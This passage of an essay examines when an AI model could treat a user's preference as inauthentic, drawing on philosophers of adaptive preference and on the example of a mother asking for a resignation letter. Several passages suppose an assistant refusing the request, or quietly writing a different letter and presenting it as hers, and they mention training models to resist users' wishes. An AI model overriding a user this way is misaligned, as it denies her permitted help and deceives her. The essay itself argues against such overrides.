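# Safeguards before an AI system treats a user's preference as inauthentic

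## What it means to call a preference inauthentic

An inauthentic preference is one that an observer judges not to be the person's own, in the sense that would normally give it authority. The idea comes from moral and political philosophy, where it grew out of a puzzle about people who seem content with very little. The same puzzle arises for AI systems because users' requests can look like the product of pressure, habit or low expectations. When a system concludes that a user's preference is inauthentic, it makes an inauthenticity judgment.

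Suppose a woman with a four-month-old baby asks an AI assistant to write her resignation letter. She explains that her husband's parents think a mother belongs at home, and that she has come to agree. She wants the letter to be warm and final.

The assistant could write the resignation letter, write it and add a line about extended leave, or first ask whether she wants to resign or only to stop for a while. It could also refuse, or write a letter requesting a year's unpaid leave and present it as the letter she asked for. If the assistant does something other than what she asked because it judges her preference inauthentic, that is an override. Refusing and quietly substituting a different letter are both overrides, but the substitution is arguably worse, since after a refusal she at least knows that she didn't get what she asked for.

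Her message doesn't show which response is right. She may have hated the job for years. Childcare may cost more than she earns. She may also have heard her in-laws' opinion so often that she can no longer remember holding another.

### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers and economists call a preference adaptive when restricted or unjust circumstances have shaped it. They disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with such preferences. The classic account, by the social theorist Jon Elster, uses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour, and stops wanting them. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, Elster (2016) used the fox to argue against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks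 so only because he was already convinced that he would never get them, so it is hard to justify the arrangement by pointing to his preference.

In Elster's account, the fox is unaware that this is happening. Elster contrasts it with character planning, in which a person sees the limits on her options and deliberately trains her wants to fit them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tried three readings of this contrast and found each inadequate. Adaptation can't be suspect merely because it has causes, since planning has causes too. It can't be suspect merely because it is unconscious either, since hunger and sleepiness also arise without a decision and nobody thinks they threaten autonomy.

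On the remaining reading, a planner's wants are governed by her higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want, while the fox's are governed only by a drive. Colburn borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. Her reluctance to wash the dishes seems more her own than her higher-order wish to be obedient. Colburn instead asks whether a preference comes from covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains it. By that test, the woman who wants to resign has a fair defence, because she names her in-laws' opinion herself, though that may be only part of the explanation.

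In his Cambridge lectures *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) described someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen thought it absurd to conclude that this man is doing well. He was arguing against the claim that happiness alone can measure a standard of living, and he distinguished being satisfied from valuing. He pointed out that a person can, without being confused, still value something she has learnt to be happy without. An observer would therefore be mistaken to treat a person's contentment as proof either that she has stopped caring about what she lacks or that she is deluded.

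The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied Sen's ideas to women she had met in India. "Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options", a chapter of her *Women and Human Development* (2000), tells the story of Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, something that followed from leaving her own family to live in her husband's home. She did not yet think that her husband was violating her rights. She held this view especially before his vasectomy, when she still expected to have children. She eventually left him, and went on to spend much of her time helping other battered women report their cases and goading the police to act on them.

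Vasanti differs from the fox in an important way. The fox once wanted the grapes, so an observer who doubts his new preference can point to his old one. Sen and Nussbaum are concerned with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes as "life-long habituation", and a person habituated from childhood may have no earlier wish to restore. Criticising her present wish then requires a different standard. Nussbaum openly supplies one, a list of central capabilities, which are the things a person should be able to do and to be.

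Nussbaum is aware of the objection that feminists who reason this way are telling real women what is good for them. Part of her case rests on a village in Andhra Pradesh where the women were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, yet did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. After a government consciousness-raising programme, they began petitioning for water, electricity and a health visitor, and Nussbaum reports that they would not choose to go back. This is decent evidence that they had been content because they knew no other way to live. But it became available only after the intervention, and a programme that had merely persuaded the women to adopt new views might have produced similar testimony.

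Her conclusions are also political. In her chapter, she asks when existing preferences should guide the choice of constitutional principles. Her political goal is capability, meaning that the state should make sure a woman in Vasanti's position can leave, but let her decide whether to do so. That argument doesn't support an assistant quietly rewriting a resignation letter.

### Four complaints about one request

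Someone who says that the woman doesn't really want to resign might mean any of four things, and they call for different responses.

Perhaps her preference is uninformed. She may not know that her employer offers a long career break, just as the villagers did not know that their water was making them ill. A person's wish can be badly informed and still be entirely her own, and the natural remedy is to give her the missing information.

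Resigning may harm her by leaving her without income in a household where other people already make the decisions. That can be true even if she has thought the matter through and knows every relevant fact. A perfectionist, who holds that some ways of living are worse for people whether or not they prefer them, doesn't need to claim that her wish is inauthentic. It is more honest to say that the choice is bad for her and defend that claim.

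A preference might also be called inauthentic because bad conditions caused it. Nussbaum's other main example is Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma did not protest. She expected things to stay as they were, and she may have been right. Sen observes that desiring is partly strategic, in that it helps make our wants credible and our aspirations viable, so it would be odd if people strongly desired what they had no hope of getting. The main problem in Jayamma's case is the wage structure. Unjust origins are also a poor test of inauthenticity, because too many preferences have them. Vasanti's determination to help battered women, for example, presumably came partly from the same marriage as her earlier resignation to being beaten.

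Only the last complaint, that the preference is not the person's own, challenges her authority to decide, and it doesn't follow from the other three. The philosopher Serene Khader has redefined adaptive preferences so that they are compatible with autonomy. Ordinary people also seem to distinguish adaptive preferences from inauthentic ones. In *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey about a woman who endures domestic violence, respondents often attributed adaptive attitudes to her and tended to regard those attitudes as rational, free and reflective of her identity. A survey can't settle what autonomy is, but this one suggests that a designer who treats "adaptive" and "not really hers" as synonyms is departing from ordinary usage.

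Evidence for one of these complaints is easily mistaken for evidence for another. An assistant may have good reason to think the woman has never heard of career breaks. That is a reason to mention them, but it isn't evidence that her wish to be at home is really her in-laws' wish.

### What would make the wish her own

On a procedural account of autonomy, a preference is autonomous if it came from, or survives, the right kind of reflection, whatever its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions. Harry Frankfurt's requires that a person identify wholeheartedly with her desire, but a hypnotist could in theory implant both the desire and the identification. John Christman therefore considers a desire authentic if the person, reflecting on how she came to have it, would neither judge it badly nor recoil from it. Friedman's version requires reflective endorsement,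 meaning that the person approves of a preference after considering it. She accepts that a woman who stays with an abusive husband out of religious conviction can be acting autonomously if those convictions are what she really cares about, although she grants that choices made under coercion are less reliable signs of what someone cares about. Paul Benson objects to such views with the example of a successful eighteen-year-old student who spends time and money on her appearance because she has absorbed the idea that looks measure worth. She has absorbed it so deeply that she probably would not have resisted acquiring it even if she had watched it happen.

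A substantive account handles Benson's student more easily, because it treats some contents, self-attitudes or social conditions as incompatible with autonomy however much the person reflects. Its strong form rules out any preference for subservience, so Thomas Hill's fictional Deferential Wife, who ranks her own interests below her husband's and seems untroubled by it, is not autonomous. Weaker versions don't restrict the content of preferences but require the person to have self-respect or a sense of her own worth. For Marina Oshana, autonomy depends on whether someone has real power over the direction of her life. Severe external constraint removes that power, whatever she thinks about it. But someone has to specify the forbidden contents or required conditions, and critics fear that people will then count as self-governing only when they choose correctly. Uma Narayan, who has written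 about secluded Sufi Pirzadi women in India, warns against treating such women as dupes. They know that veiling and seclusion restrict their education and movement, and they also value the standing these bring. Narayan would count any normal adult's choice as autonomous unless serious impairment or outright coercion is present.

The two accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same resignation letter. A proceduralist asks whether the woman would keep her wish after thinking about her in-laws' influence and the alternatives, so her own answer carries great weight. Someone with a strong substantive view may think that a wish to defer to her husband's parents is inauthentic because of its content, which makes asking her almost pointless. Designers take a side even if they have never heard of this debate. Instructing a system to flag "submissive" requests assumes a substantive account,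 while instructing it to check whether the user has thought the request over assumes a procedural one.

### Where an AI system makes the judgment

The assistant's judgment is most visible in its reply, where it asks a question, adds a caution, or declines. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) remark in *Positive Alignment* that language models already push back against requests and lightly chastise the people who make them. Whether or not the pushback is justified, the woman can read it and argue with it, but she has no such chance when the assistant alters the letter without telling her.

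A component that she never sees can also make the judgment. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, might tag her message as a sign of family pressure and pass it to a more cautious model. A recommender might stop showing her articles by women who left work and were glad of it. Laukkonen and colleagues note that recommendation systems shape what people see and what stands out to them. They also suggest that an assistant's long-term memory could separate different orders of preference, so that reflective values and long-term projects take priority over impulsive requests. If the woman's memory file lists "career" as a long-term project, such a system might discount her resignation before it starts writing a reply. She would have little contestability, meaning the practical ability to learn of a judgment, dispute it and have it changed.

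The last place where this judgment can be made is in training, before the model meets any user. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the sort they rate higher. If raters are instructed to mark down answers that help women leave work at a relative's urging, the finished model will be less inclined to give that help in every such conversation. Ratings depend on norms even without such an instruction. Laukkonen and colleagues cite an argument by Zhi-Xuan and others that raters score answers against criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than report their personal wishes. *Positive Alignment* goes further and proposes training data that would teach models, when needed, to resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals.

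These are proposals, and the memory and training schemes in particular may never take this form. Still, an AI system that gives one bad reply misjudges one woman, while a bad line in a rating guideline can lead it to misjudge everyone who makes a similar request, without leaving a record of a decision about any of them. Laukkonen and colleagues put the number of people who use standalone AI systems each month above one billion.

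### From doubting preferences to resisting them

The worry about adaptation entered the literature on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values) as an argument about design. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things a system might follow: instructions, intentions, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences a person would have if informed and rational, the person's interests, and moral values. The paper predates the wide use of chat assistants and is mostly about agents that learn by maximising a reward.

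Revealed preferences fared badly in the comparison. They are hard to infer, because many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour optimal. A woman who resigns from her job, for example, may love being with her baby, dread her manager, or be afraid of her in-laws. Even if a system inferred preferences correctly, three problems would remain, because people want things that harm them, have wishes about how others should live, and have preferences that adapt to their circumstances. On the last point, Gabriel quotes Sen's remark that a person with few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone raised in better circumstances. Such people may want less because they wrongly believe it is all they are entitled to hope for, and a system that followed their preferences would be relying on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

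Gabriel allows that informed preferences might come closer to what people authentically want. But nobody can observe them directly, so a designer has to apply a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences people actually show. Full information is also compatible with wanting to hurt oneself. He argues instead for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. Someone could accept all his objections to preferences as the target of design and still be unable to tell whether this particular woman's wish is an adapted one.

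By 2026 the discussion had moved on to what a system may do about an inauthentic preference. Laukkonen and colleagues define positive alignment as building AI that actively supports human flourishing while remaining safe. They acknowledge that this invites paternalism, acting against or around a person's wishes for her own good, and leave several questions open. When may a system constrain, redirect or resist what a user says she wants, in the name of her implied or longer-term flourishing? What if its assessment starkly contradicts her own? Who has the standing to define flourishing, and who is accountable to whom if the system systematically fails some groups?

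They offer a partial answer by distinguishing consented guidance, where the user authorises the system to hold her to her own higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, where someone else sets the goals. This distinction works tolerably well when she has stated a goal. If the woman told the assistant last year that she meant to run her department one day, it can remind her of that, and she can reply that having a child changed her mind. The distinction works much less well when the doubt is about lifelong habituation. Anyone who distrusts her wish to resign because of how she was raised has the same reason to distrust whatever she authorises. Inferring a long-term goal she never stated is also different from holding her to one she did, though both can be described as supporting her flourishing.

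Designers and reviewers who want these questions answered before a system acts can take the safeguards in this order:

1. Decide whether the system should judge authenticity at all.
2. Set the criteria with the communities they will affect.
3. Rule out other explanations of the request.
4. Weigh the evidence against what a mistake would cost.
5. Ask the user whether she endorses the preference on reflection.
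6. Tell her about the judgment and let her challenge it.
7. Widen her options before overriding her choice.

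## Whether an AI system should make this judgment at all

A designer can avoid many of the later difficulties by deciding that the system won't judge authenticity at all. Several philosophers have defended this restraint, although they had governments and aid agencies in mind rather than software. Others think that refusing to judge means abandoning the people whom oppression has harmed most. Some philosophers take a middle position and would call some preferences harmful without denying that they belong to the person.

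### The case for leaving preferences alone

Uma Narayan sets a low bar for autonomy, which an adult fails to meet only if seriously impaired or outright coerced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wanted to limit the state's grounds for interfering with voluntary choices. With a low bar, officials can't dismiss a woman's choice as non-autonomous merely because they dislike it. The woman who wants to resign meets this bar unless she is seriously unwell or someone is forcing her, and her in-laws' opinion of working mothers doesn't count as force.

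The exception for impairment could cover too many people, though. Sarah Buss, who defends a similar view, lists pain, fear, anxiety, fatigue, depression and obsession among the afflictions that can undermine self-government when severe enough to distort reasoning. The mother of a four-month-old is probably exhausted and may be depressed. If an assistant treated every tired parent as impaired, Narayan's standard would protect very few parents of infants. A chat message is also a poor basis for diagnosis, so a designer who adopts the standard has to set a high threshold for impairment.

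Critics say this minimal standard overlooks how oppressive norms affect people who are neither ill nor coerced. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, replies that the best-known examples don't show norms changing what people want. She defines preferring one thing to another as being disposed to choose it after due deliberation with all the relevant information. On this definition, a preference is a ranking and doesn't require craving, so a woman can prefer clean water without yearning for it.

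In Baber's reconstruction, Vasanti ranked a home without beatings first, a home with occasional beatings second, and destitution without beatings last. Vasanti had good reason to think the first option was unavailable, because custom was against her own family taking her back. But her family did take her back, and she left her husband. Her beliefs about her options had changed while her ranking stayed the same. Baber similarly reads Jayamma's patience at the brick kiln as a sensible refusal to fret about a better job that nobody was offering. She also doubts that the villagers in Andhra Pradesh would ever have said they enjoyed malnutrition. They started petitioning once they learnt that improvement was feasible.

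For contrast, Baber describes the hostages in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery. They became attached to their captors and rejected help from the authorities, and one of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Years later Ehnmark said her values and morals had changed. Baber accepts that preferences can adapt in this way but thinks it is rare. People who have only been settling for the least bad option tend to take a better one when they believe it is real.

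Some survey results Baber discusses are harder to interpret. The share of Nigerian women who said a husband may beat his wife fell from 44 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2013, and in Benin from 39 to 10 percent over a similar period. Baber suspects that many of the earlier respondents were reporting the local rule rather than endorsing it, and that education and wealth later made women aware of other rules. She may be right, but the same decline would appear if women had internalized the norm and later abandoned it.

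Baber defines a preference as whatever a person would choose with full information, and she accepts that people can therefore be mistaken about their own preferences. An assistant could use this definition to claim that it knows the woman's preference better than she does, which would bring back Gabriel's corrective lens. But Baber's practical advice is to give disadvantaged people more information and better options, which leaves the choice with them.

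Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether typical examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. If he is right, even a classifier that accurately detects adaptive preferences is detecting the wrong thing.

### The case for a substantive standard

Baber's approach assumes that information and options will reveal what a person wants. Susan Babbitt doubts that this always works. She supposes that the Deferential Wife reasons well, has complete information and can vividly imagine the consequences of each of her options. Babbitt thinks the wife would still choose deference, because being inferior to men is part of her sense of herself. That sense would have to change before she could choose what is in her interest. If some users resemble her, an assistant that mentions career breaks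 and waits for a reply will learn only how strongly they have absorbed the norm.

Natalie Stoljar's best-known paper applies a similar idea to particular norms. Khader's *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* summarises Stoljar's view as saying that women don't act autonomously when they are in the grip of internalised oppressive norms, such as the idea that having children matters more for women than education. The in-laws' belief that a mother belongs at home is similar. Anita Superson holds that deformed desires, meaning desires for what oppresses the person who has them, arise only where that person's autonomy is already damaged.

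Ann Cudd adds a political reason for not taking such desires at face value. Reviewing Serene Khader's 2011 book on adaptive preferences for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she writes that people who have come to prefer oppressive conditions act in ways that sustain them. It then seems cruel to take away what they claim to like, so respect for their preferences becomes an obstacle to change. She also suggests considering how such preferences harm others. If managers learn to expect new mothers to leave, the woman's resignation may hurt her colleagues' chances of promotion. An assistant that writes many thousands of warm resignation letters without comment is not obviously neutral about this.

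Marina Oshana judges autonomy by a person's circumstances, whatever her preferences. The woman in her example "Taliban Woman" is not allowed to support herself, has no legal custody of her children, travels only with a male relative's permission, and knows she will be harshly punished for any show of independence. Oshana denies that she is autonomous, even if she endorses this life. By the same reasoning, a competent prisoner who has just been freed is autonomous even if he would like to go back. An assistant applying this view to the resignation letter would need to know whether the woman resigning has her own money and could return to work, which would matter much more than how she feels about her in-laws.

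Diana Meyers objects that some people flourish by defying the norms around them, so oppression doesn't always destroy autonomy. Others find it disrespectful to contradict a competent woman about what matters in her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Daventry and Stoljar both deny that calling someone non-autonomous implies disrespect. They may be right about the description alone, but an assistant that judges a user non-autonomous will normally use that judgment to decide how to treat her request, and she can reasonably object to that.

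### Calling a preference harmful but still hers

Khader agrees with the defenders of a substantive standard that institutions should sometimes question what deprived people want, but she disagrees with them about what has gone wrong. In *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, Khader (2009) argued that defining adaptive preferences as those formed without the right kind of reflection picks out the wrong preferences and gives institutions poor practical guidance. The definition is attractive because it would let an institution question some preferences without taking sides about the good life, but she concluded that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good.

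The definition in her 2011 book, which Cudd quotes in her review, has three parts, and a preference has to meet all of them to count as adaptive:

1. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it under conditions that are not conducive to basic flourishing.
3. We believe that she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it critically and had better conditions.

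The definition doesn't mention autonomy. It also doesn't require the bad conditions to have caused the preference, because Khader wants to avoid portraying people as mere products of their deprivation. Leaving a job isn't in itself inconsistent with basic flourishing, so the woman's wish to resign doesn't meet the first part of the definition unless resigning would leave her destitute, unsafe or comparably badly off. If she would keep the wish in better conditions, it doesn't meet the third part.

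Khader has several reasons for treating lost flourishing, rather than lost autonomy, as the fault in adaptive preferences. Oppressed people often make reasonable choices from a poor set of options, and calling them non-autonomous hides this. Treating some values as incompatible with autonomy also encourages outsiders to tell people to abandon their existing values altogether. And people with adaptive preferences still want some of what is good for them. A woman who puts up with her husband's violence might still insist on seeing a doctor or keeping her own savings, and someone who wants to help her can start from there. Khader keeps her notion of flourishing vague and minimal, and expects outsiders to rule out three common misreadings and then work out the details with the people concerned.

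Cudd objects that this argument draws a metaphysical conclusion from moral or practical premises. Even if it is wrong or useless to tell people to abandon parts of their culture, their preferences may still not be autonomous, just as a diagnosis can be true even when it would be unkind to mention it. She also asks why anyone should call a preference adaptive when it leads to a rational choice in bad conditions, since the problem seems to lie in the conditions.

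Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, in effect answers Cudd's point. Philosophers' intuitions about autonomy under oppression conflict, and theorists use "autonomy" as a technical term to settle whose decisions deserve deference. Khader argues that when several reasonable definitions compete, we may ask what would happen if people adopted each of them. This doesn't fully answer Cudd, because someone could still want to know whether the woman's wish is really her own, whatever the consequences of saying so. Her argument is more persuasive for software. A field labelled "autonomous" in a user's profile exists to change how a system treats her, so its consequences are most of what there is to evaluate.

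Rosa Terlazzo's *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014) makes an objection to Nussbaum that Terlazzo thinks also applies to Khader's perfectionism. She distinguishes two kinds of respect that we owe to everybody. Primary recognition respect requires us to let people live by their own convictions. Secondary recognition respect also requires us not to dismiss those convictions as worthless merely because they conflict with an official list of goods. Nussbaum shows primary respect, since she wants governments to offer capabilities without forcing anyone to use them. But a woman who sincerely rejects something on Nussbaum's list still learns that her government regards her preference as defective.

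Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, proposes judging the options a person had rather than the one she preferred. On this view, someone can be insufficiently autonomous because her circumstances offered her too little, but no way of life is ruled out in itself. A woman's wish to stay at home with her baby would be suspect only if she had no decent alternative, such as a good job to return to.

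Terlazzo (2018) also argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from the standpoint of one period of her life and unobjectionable from another, because some experiences transform people. Having a child is plausibly one such experience. If so, an assistant that remembers the woman's old ambition to run her department can't assume that the ambition outranks what she wants now.

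One could combine the two accounts and count a preference as adaptive only if it is both incompatible with basic flourishing and not autonomous. The results would then depend on which alternatives make a preference autonomous. If the alternatives must be valuable by an outside standard, the test will catch more of the cases that reformers worry about. A test that requires only alternatives the person herself found worth serious thought is more respectful of her but will miss some of those cases. An assistant has reason to choose the more respectful version, because any outside standard it applied would be the developer's.

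### How a definition of autonomy can license paternalism

The 2020 paper is aimed at accounts like Oshana's, which Khader calls socially constitutive. On these accounts, decent social conditions don't merely help people to become autonomous; they are part of what autonomy is. Two women might endorse being submissive housewives after exactly the same reflection, and only the one whose society gave her a way out would count as autonomous. The argument against such accounts goes as follows:

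1. Autonomy entitles a person to make the decisions in her own life.
2. Autonomy consists partly in living under decent social conditions.
3. Oppressed people, by definition, don't live under such conditions.
4. Oppressed people are therefore less autonomous than the people who dominate them, and have a weaker claim to make their own decisions.
5. The usual objection to coercing someone for her own good is that it violates her autonomy, and this objection loses its force against people who lack autonomy.
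6. Since opportunities are part of autonomy, forcing opportunities on someone can even count as making her more autonomous.

Khader illustrates the result with a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents propose. There are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage offers some economic security. If aid workers decide that she isn't autonomous, they have little reason to find out why she is leaving school. If they also think of autonomy as having opportunities, they can prevent the marriage and believe they have increased her ability to do what she wants, even though she may have lost her only way out of poverty.

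These accounts also make some losses hard to see. Khader imagines Lydia, a lawyer and woman of colour who straightens her hair, dresses expensively and suppresses her irritation because this helps her career. She has come to enjoy these practices. A reform that ended them might be good for women in the long run, but it would take away something Lydia cares about. Anyone who counts new opportunities and self-government as parts of a single good can say that the opportunities have made up for her loss, whatever she says.

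Khader expects that overriding people often won't help them, which makes these concerns more serious. A restriction on beauty practices might reduce sexism towards disabled women but strengthen the prejudice that they have no sexuality, and it might confirm the view that women need others to decide for them. Oppressed people can also have what Narayan calls "real stakes" in unjust arrangements. For example, some veiled women depend for their income on a shrine that attracts visitors partly because of the women's visible purity, and closing it would make them poorer. When reformers ignore people's resistance, they also lose information about what the reform is doing. People who seem mistaken about their own interests are often making a correct judgment that outsiders are badly placed to make.

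Oshana replies that oppression reduces people's autonomy and that defining autonomy does nothing to them. Khader answers that people also use definitions to justify how they treat others. She cites a collection on autonomy whose editors report that some readers of relational accounts infer that women's "bad" choices need not be respected. Their report shows that some people draw this inference, but not how often it changes a policy. Oshana also accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes needed to preserve a person's autonomy, so at least one defender of these accounts agrees with the conclusion.

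Stoljar's reply is more promising. She argues that women need the freedom not to follow oppressive norms, which is a reason to offer them opportunities but not to force them to take any. Khader finds this arbitrary, because the usual reason for not forcing people is respect for their autonomy, and these accounts define autonomy in a way that rules out that reason. She adds that coercion is the best way to secure some opportunities, because a norm may survive until everyone stops complying at once. Clare Chambers, for example, has argued for banning breast implants to free women from the expectation that they have large breasts. But an assistant replying to one woman doesn't face this problem. It can tell her about part-time work without forbidding anything, so Stoljar's position is easier to defend in this case than in legislation. A training rule against helping any woman resign at a relative's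 urging would be much more like Chambers's ban.

Catriona Mackenzie separates autonomy into three dimensions: self-determination, which includes having opportunities; self-governance, which concerns the skills to make and carry out decisions; and self-authorisation, which means regarding oneself as entitled to decide. With this separation, reformers could work on missing opportunities without implying that anyone reasons badly. Khader objects that it doesn't prevent paternalism unless self-governance takes priority, and that giving it priority suggests self-governance was the core of autonomy all along. This is a fair objection to a theory, but a designer can stipulate the priority by specifying that a lack of options is never grounds for discounting a user's decision.

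Khader acknowledges that the argument doesn't show that oppression leaves everyone's powers of reflection intact. Someone can accept the argument and still hold that deprivation sometimes prevents people from developing those powers, and that whether it has done so in a given case is an empirical question. The argument rules out assuming the answer just because a person is oppressed.

### What changes when the judge is an AI system

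A human adviser who suspects that a wish isn't the woman's own usually knows something about her life, but an assistant may have only one message. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) uses Sen's capability approach to model when an AI system assists a person. It writes what someone manages to do and be as b = f(x; s, c), where x is her resources, s the relevant conditions of her society, c her own characteristics, and f the way she uses her resources. Her freedom is the set of all the values of b that she could reach by choosing among the resources and uses open to her. The resignation letter reveals one value of b, being at home with her baby. Nearly every view above that permits doubts about her preference makes them depend on the rest of the set, which the assistant can't see.

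London and Heidari also argue that when a system repairs some lack of capability, the repair has to help the person pursue projects that contribute to her freedom or well-being. Otherwise, it may amount to unjustified paternalism or domination. They don't currently intend anyone to automate compliance with their criteria, and they expect any attempt to face serious ethical and technical difficulties.

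More data about a user's current circumstances might not be enough to judge whether her preference is authentic. *Adaptive preferences in medicine*, a paper in medical ethics, argues against evaluating a patient's preferences in isolation, because her outlook and her world shaped each other long before she entered the clinic. It proposes understanding how the preference came to make sense to her. A doctor who sees a patient regularly can at least attempt this. An AI assistant with no memory of earlier conversations knows very little of a user's history, and even one with a long memory knows only what she happened to mention.

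An assistant is also usually absent after it gives advice. Baber distinguishes a settled preference from a reluctant compromise by seeing what a person does when something better becomes available. Khader's definition includes a prediction about how the person would respond to better conditions. A friend who talks the woman out of resigning can look after the baby, lend her money or admit next year that the advice was bad. If the assistant's prediction is wrong, she lives with the consequences and the system may never receive a correction.

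Scale makes this worse because women who consult the same model will all face the same prejudice. Separate advisers have different prejudices, so a woman who gets a patronising answer from one can try another. Khader warns that paternalism moves decisions from oppressed people to dominant ones. With an AI system, they would move to a developer that most of those users can't influence.

Still, an AI system's judgments about authenticity can be easier to check than a person's. People judge one another's authenticity constantly, often inconsistently and usually without writing anything down. A reviewer can send a model the same resignation letter with the in-laws described as Catholic, Hindu or secular and compare the replies, which nobody could do with a careers adviser or a relative. The system can also record that it made a judgment and what it did as a result. These advantages depend on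 someone keeping the records and running the tests, and they don't make the judgment correct. A system that makes the same mistake consistently is easier to catch than an erratic person, but it does more damage before anyone catches it.

### What each view would let the assistant do

None of these philosophers was writing about chat assistants, so the following table extends their views to the resignation letter and does not report their own verdicts.

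| View | When the assistant may doubt that the wish is hers | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Narayan | She is seriously impaired, or someone is forcing her | Write the letter; if there are signs of force, first ask whether she is safe |
| Baber | Very rarely, as in the Stockholm case | Write the letter and mention leave or other options she may not know about |
| Stoljar, Superson and Cudd | The wish rests on an oppressive norm that she has absorbed | Challenge the norm openly and offer alternatives; a strict version might allow refusal |
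| Oshana | Other people control the important parts of her life | Help her gain money, rights or a way back to work; in extreme cases, perhaps refuse |
| Khader | Not because she is oppressed | Discuss any serious threat to her basic well-being, then leave the decision to her |
| Terlazzo | She had no decent alternative | Describe real alternatives, without treating life at home as an inferior choice |
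| The combined account | She had no live alternative, and resigning threatens her basic well-being | Offer alternatives and discuss the threat, but only if both conditions hold |

The views differ much more about whether her wish is authentic than about how the assistant should reply. All of them allow the assistant to tell her about a career break, and none gives it a good reason to write a different letter and present it as the one she requested. In ordinary cases, then, judging her wish inauthentic gives the assistant almost no options it didn't already have. The judgment matters mainly when the assistant is going to refuse or change what she asked for, which is also when its ignorance of her life matters most.

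That is a strong reason for an assistant not to judge authenticity by default. It can still respond to missing information, danger or coercion without calling a preference inauthentic, and it can disagree with her in-laws if it has an argument to offer. If Babbitt is right, this default will leave some users with wishes that a closer and more persistent friend might have helped them give up. Designers should accept that drawback in a general-purpose assistant. They might reasonably decide otherwise for a narrower service, such as one that a woman joins because she wants help resisting her family's pressure.

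A decision not to judge also has to apply to the whole system. If the developer tells the assistant to respect users' choices, but raters mark down "submissive" requests and a classifier sends them to a more cautious model, the system is still judging whether users' preferences are authentic.

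## Setting the criteria with the communities they affect

A specialized service might need criteria for judging whether a preference is authentic, even if a general-purpose assistant never makes such judgments. Suppose a charity advises mothers whose relatives want them to give up work, and the woman who wants to resign has joined the service. The charity has to tell the model which requests to doubt. It might start with a rule that a member's wish is suspect if her relatives pressured her into it.

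That rule would apply to the resignation, but also to a member who is going back to work early because her own mother kept nagging her to. If the charity wants the model to doubt only the first woman, it needs a reason to think that leaving work is worse for her than returning would be, and that is a view about what is good for people. Khader drew the same conclusion about aid agencies. Once the rule contains such a view, it matters who writes it. Designers who have never shared a house with their in-laws may see only what the woman gives up by deferring to hers, and miss the childcare, company and peace she gets in return.

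### A list or a discussion

Nussbaum would give the charity a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily integrity and being able to laugh and play. She thinks a just society owes every citizen a minimum level of each. Sen started the capability approach but refuses to supply a list. Jansson (2016), in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’*, quotes his objection to "one predetermined canonical list of capabilities, chosen by a theorist" without public discussion. Sen accepts that people may list capabilities, but he thinks the public should discuss what belongs on the list, and why, before a theorist settles it.

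Nussbaum replies that her list reflects a consensus across cultures and stays open to change. She also finds Sen's approach not useful, because a procedure with no content can't separate adaptive preferences from other preferences. Critics add that if citizens decide by majority vote, the majority may suppress what a minority values.

Instead of a list, Sen wants elections, a free press, and conversations in which people examine their values with others who live differently. He compares an untested judgment to the impression that the sun and the moon are the same size, which is natural for anyone standing on the earth. A mother who left work ten years ago can tell the woman things about resigning that the woman can't yet see. The charity's designers also have a limited view, and the woman could correct some of their assumptions. But as Jansson observes, Sen says very little about who should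 deliberate, where, or on whose initiative.

Jansson mainly objects that Sen's procedure is itself perfectionist. The conversations are meant to get people to examine their values and keep those they endorse for a reason. This assumes, before any conversation takes place, that self-direction is good for people. It also rules out other ways of deciding what to value, such as relying on tradition, scripture or one's grandmother. Sen could answer that he requires autonomy only in a formal sense, so that a person may value anything she wants to want. Jansson thinks this answer fails because even formal autonomy presupposes that self-examination is good for people, and because Sen's worry about adaptive preferences suggests that he wants more than formal autonomy. She sympathises with his ideal and thinks he could simply admit to holding it.

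The charge seems right but less serious than it first appears, because a commitment to reflection excludes fewer ways of life than ten required capabilities might. It may not even exclude deferring to the grandmother, since a woman who says "my mother-in-law raised five children and I trust her judgment" has given a reason. Still, a rule such as "doubt wishes the member hasn't thought through" is not neutral. The charity should put it to its members along with the other rules, because some of them may consider trusting an elder a good way to decide.

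### Starting with a vague idea and filling it in

Khader's method falls between the two. Outsiders bring her minimal idea of flourishing, which she thinks is not tied to any particular culture, and the people concerned help decide what it requires in their circumstances.

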